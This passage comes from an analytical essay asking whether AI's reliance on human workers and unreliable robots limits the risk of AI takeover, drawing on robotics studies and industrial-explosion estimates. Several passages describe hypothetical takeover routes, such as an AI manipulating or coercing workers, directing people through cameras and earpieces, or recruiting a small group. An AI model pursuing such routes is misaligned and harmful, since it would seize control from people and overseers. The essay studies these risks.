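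The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a reassuring conclusion by a different argument. In their essay on AI as a "normal technology", they distinguish an AI system's capability from its power. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they predict that people and organisations will keep most of the control, and that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. In the slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, and the adoption of those products, and argues that each stage has its own speed limits. The slow spread of working robots fits this view well, although the view doesn't depend on it.

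The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims about slow spread and speed limits. It also rejects the idea that people can stay safe by controlling AI systems without aligning them, that is, without giving them the goals their developers intend.

Even if AI systems continue to depend on human workers, people may not stay in charge. Cotra points out that AI systems could take over while they still needed these workers, by manipulating or coercing them. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people would refuse. Dependence also wouldn't stop a person from using AI to cause a catastrophe, or deter an AI system whose goals didn't require it to keep running. The gap most directly reduces the risk that an AI system that needs to survive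 would kill everyone.

### Factories built for clumsy robots

One reply to the hopeful argument is that AI could become self-sufficient without robots that can cope with an ordinary home. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that production requires dexterity today because people designed it around human hands. A robot doesn't have to grip a drill if an engineer can bolt the drill to its arm. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, so good control can make up for a poor hand.

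Lee partly agrees. He says cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people had rebuilt the world's machines with bigger knobs. He says a rapid rise in the number of such robots would be a sign that he was wrong.

Commercial records support this reply for routine production. Amazon's Vulcan and Boston Dynamics' Stretch work well because people arranged the job around them. Repair is harder to arrange in advance. A damaged cable or a flooded pump room is no longer in the state its designers planned for, and much of the infrastructure is outdoors and spread over long distances. Designers could make parts easier to swap, but that would first require replacing an enormous amount of existing equipment.

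Binder also argues that growth wouldn't be held back much if a few tasks still required people. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because those freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. This is a good argument about growth, but it doesn't apply to self-sufficiency. Without people, a single essential task that no machine could do would eventually stop production.

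### Project Fetch

Another reply is that AI systems that are very good at software could speed up robotics. Anthropic has tested an early form of this with robot dogs.

In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and gave each a day to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude, the company's AI model. *Project Fetch* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, where the other team got so stuck that the organisers gave it a hint. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball autonomously.

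Each condition had only one team, so a single skilled or unlucky member could have changed the result. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so working without it may have slowed them more than it would slow other people.

The second phase of *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) gave most of the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands.

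| | Time for the four tasks that both human teams had completed |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Opus 4.7 alone (average of three trials) | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

This is a large improvement in less than a year, without any special effort to train Claude for robotics. But Claude still failed to fetch the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball but couldn't control the push precisely enough. The robot's own software handled the walking, so the test didn't measure whether Claude could develop that kind of low-level control. The result is strong evidence that AI can speed up the programming around a robot, but weak evidence that it can solve the contact and movement problems that make manipulation unreliable.

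### Language models in control of robots

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested those harder problems with several companies' models. In a simulated kitchen, the models chose each movement of a robot arm themselves and completed between 0% and 5.5% of tasks. They did far better when they supervised a VLA and could accept, change or replace its proposed movements. On familiar tasks, however, every model supervising the VLA did worse than the VLA alone, because the models overrode good movements. On three new tasks that the VLA could never do alone, the strongest models had some successes.

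The models were also too slow to balance a legged robot in real time, which takes about 83 commands a second. They could issue only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The researchers paused the simulator while the models computed, which isn't possible with a real robot. When the models controlled a real robot dog, none completed even one loop of an office corridor. One walked the robot into a bin, which caught on its leg, and another sent it towards a glass door that reflected the target.

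Newer models do much better when they can write programs and practise. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave three models a two-armed robot and up to 12 hours of practice on each of five tasks, such as standing a cup upright and spelling a word with letters. It then compared how well the robot did in new scenes when it ran a program the model had finished beforehand and when the model watched and directed it throughout.

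| Model | Finished program | Live control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.6% | Not tested |

These scores include partial credit, and the 88% comes from only 25 attempts. Live control was also slow, with a median of 12.8 minutes per attempt. Still, these are general-purpose models, and *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports success rates of at least 80% in seven of eight task configurations with a similar approach. In simulation, Wang and colleagues found that models with higher general ability were usually better at programming robots, so progress in software seems to carry over to robots.

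The robots' results in practice overstated how well they would do in new scenes. Practice ended when a robot succeeded ten times in a row. This happened in six cases, but only one of the six programs then succeeded in all ten new scenes. The robots reset the scenes themselves during practice and seldom created difficult ones. When Opus 5 practised pushing a T-shaped block into place, only 10 of 64 starting positions required a turn of more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of 10 in the test.

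An automated researcher can also build on its own mistakes. In one simulated run, Opus 5 wrote a check for whether the robot had placed an object correctly. The check recorded 699 successes, 91% of them false. Because the model had saved the check as reliable, every later session used it. The run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, while two otherwise identical runs reached 15.5% and 23.6%.

### How much trial time limits faster research

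If physical trials take up a share *s* of a research project, and AI does everything else *k* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

Suppose trials take half of a research project's time. Doing the other half ten times as fast makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast, and even doing it instantly would only double the project's speed. To speed it up further, researchers have to shorten the trials, run more of them at once or replace them with simulation.

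In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) manage whole experiments on up to eight robot stations at once. People first helped the agents build automatic ways to reset each scene and judge the result. Then, without human help, the agents tested training methods, read the research literature and copied one another's best ideas.

The agents developed policies with a 99% success rate on fiddly tasks such as putting pins in a box and cutting a zip tie. But the robot could retry up to eight times, and a robot that succeeded in only 44% of independent attempts would also have a 99% chance of succeeding within eight attempts. In ordinary work, retries are fine if they are quick and failed attempts do no damage.

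Going from one robot to eight cut the time to learn to push the T-shaped block from about five hours to two, but increased total robot time from about five hours to about 16. The agents spent more time reading one another's results, so each robot stood idle more often, and the computing cost rose faster than the number of robots.

Simulation saves more trial time, but success there may not carry over to a real robot. Xiao and colleagues compared three coding agents that all learned a block-pushing task in simulation, and two of them failed on the real robot. *SimEX* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, describes a coding agent that corrects the simulator as well as the robot's tools, which could narrow the gap between simulated and real performance.

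Testing for wear is harder to speed up. During practice for *SEAR*, robots wore through their gripper pads. Checking that a hand lasts 5,000 hours takes about seven months of continuous running, even if a laboratory tests many hands at once. Harsher tests can sometimes reveal faults sooner. Hardware also has to be built before it can be tested. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), coding agents designed every robot, but the researchers built and tested all of them by hand.

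Based on these studies, AI will probably speed up robotics, and it has already sped up programming. The studies don't show how much faster robotics will advance, because the tasks were small and the agents started with hardware, simulators and vision software that people had made. The time that trials take looks like a serious limit for a laboratory with a few robots but a much weaker one for a company with thousands, except when the trials test how long the machines last.

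### The industrial explosion

A third reply is that production could grow exponentially once robots can help build robots. Factories today need human workers, whom they can't manufacture. If robots could do the work, factories could produce their own workforce. Researchers at Forethought call this growth an industrial explosion.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide an industrial explosion into three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots and automated factories reproduce themselves, and finally machines build things with atomic precision. They discuss a case for production eventually doubling every week, as well as the limits natural resources would set. The first stage doesn't need capable robots, so unreliable robots wouldn't prevent the explosion from starting.

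Binder estimates how fast an automated economy could grow, using US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. If machines did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made, output would double in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If half the output went to people instead, it would double every 20 months. Production would grow about a thousandfold in ten years if it doubled every year, but in ten weeks if it doubled every week, which would leave governments almost no time to respond.

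Binder finds that robots and chips make up so little of the total that even a tenfold rise in their cost would barely slow growth. This partly answers Lee's worry about durability, because a robot that lasts a tenth as long costs about ten times as much per hour of work. Durability still matters to the first buyers. A $30,000 robot that worked day and night in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If it wore out after one week, it would cost about $179 an hour.

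The estimate also assumes AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, including operating machines, and Binder says current systems are not close to that. Even with such AI, electricity generation in his model takes about four years to double and two more to double again, and factories might employ more people during the boom. So even if growth were explosive, AI would still depend on human workers for some years, unless it found a faster route than the one he models.

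Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate how many humanoids ordinary manufacturers could make without robots building robots. Companies made about 16,000 in 2025. If robots became useful enough for demand to surge at the end of 2027, production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Building a new factory takes at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current output would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

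Cotra thinks a sizeable AI population would need millions of robot bodies. Manufacturers could supply that many within several years of a surge in demand, but demand won't surge until robots become useful.

### What deployment records can and can't settle

Deployment records are strong evidence that AI systems could not keep power plants and chip factories running without people today. Robots that still need people to handle a difficult pair of trousers or a jammed parcel will not soon be able to maintain a power grid alone. Someone who thinks AI risk is low can reasonably cite this as a reason that AI is unlikely to cause human extinction in the next year or two and keep running afterward.

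The same records also support part of the pessimists' reply, because they show that robots become reliable much sooner when people simplify the job. Slow progress in homes is therefore a poor guide to how soon factories could run without people.

The records are much weaker evidence about how long the dependence will last. They describe robots that human engineers developed, mostly with modest help from AI. If AI came to do most robotics research, past rates of improvement could be a poor guide to future ones. Pessimists still have to show that AI-led research would make robot hands more durable and repairs more reliable, since Project Fetch's large gains were in programming. Optimists can't infer decades of safety from a 56% success rate in 2026 without assuming that progress will stay slow.

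Deployment records can't show whether other premises are true, such as whether AI systems will develop dangerous goals, whether people would notice in time, or whether people would refuse to work for an AI that had gained power. The records also reveal little about routes that avoid ordinary robots, such as using the tiny, partly biological machines that Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI might design. Someone could accept all the evidence about unreliable robots and still think the risk of losing control to AI is high.

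Cotra suggests measuring AI's dependence on people directly, by mapping the work behind its chips and power and counting the people who do it. She guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI system might need to coerce or recruit only a small group. If the number is 30 million now, automation would have to replace 99.99% of those people to reduce it to 3,000.
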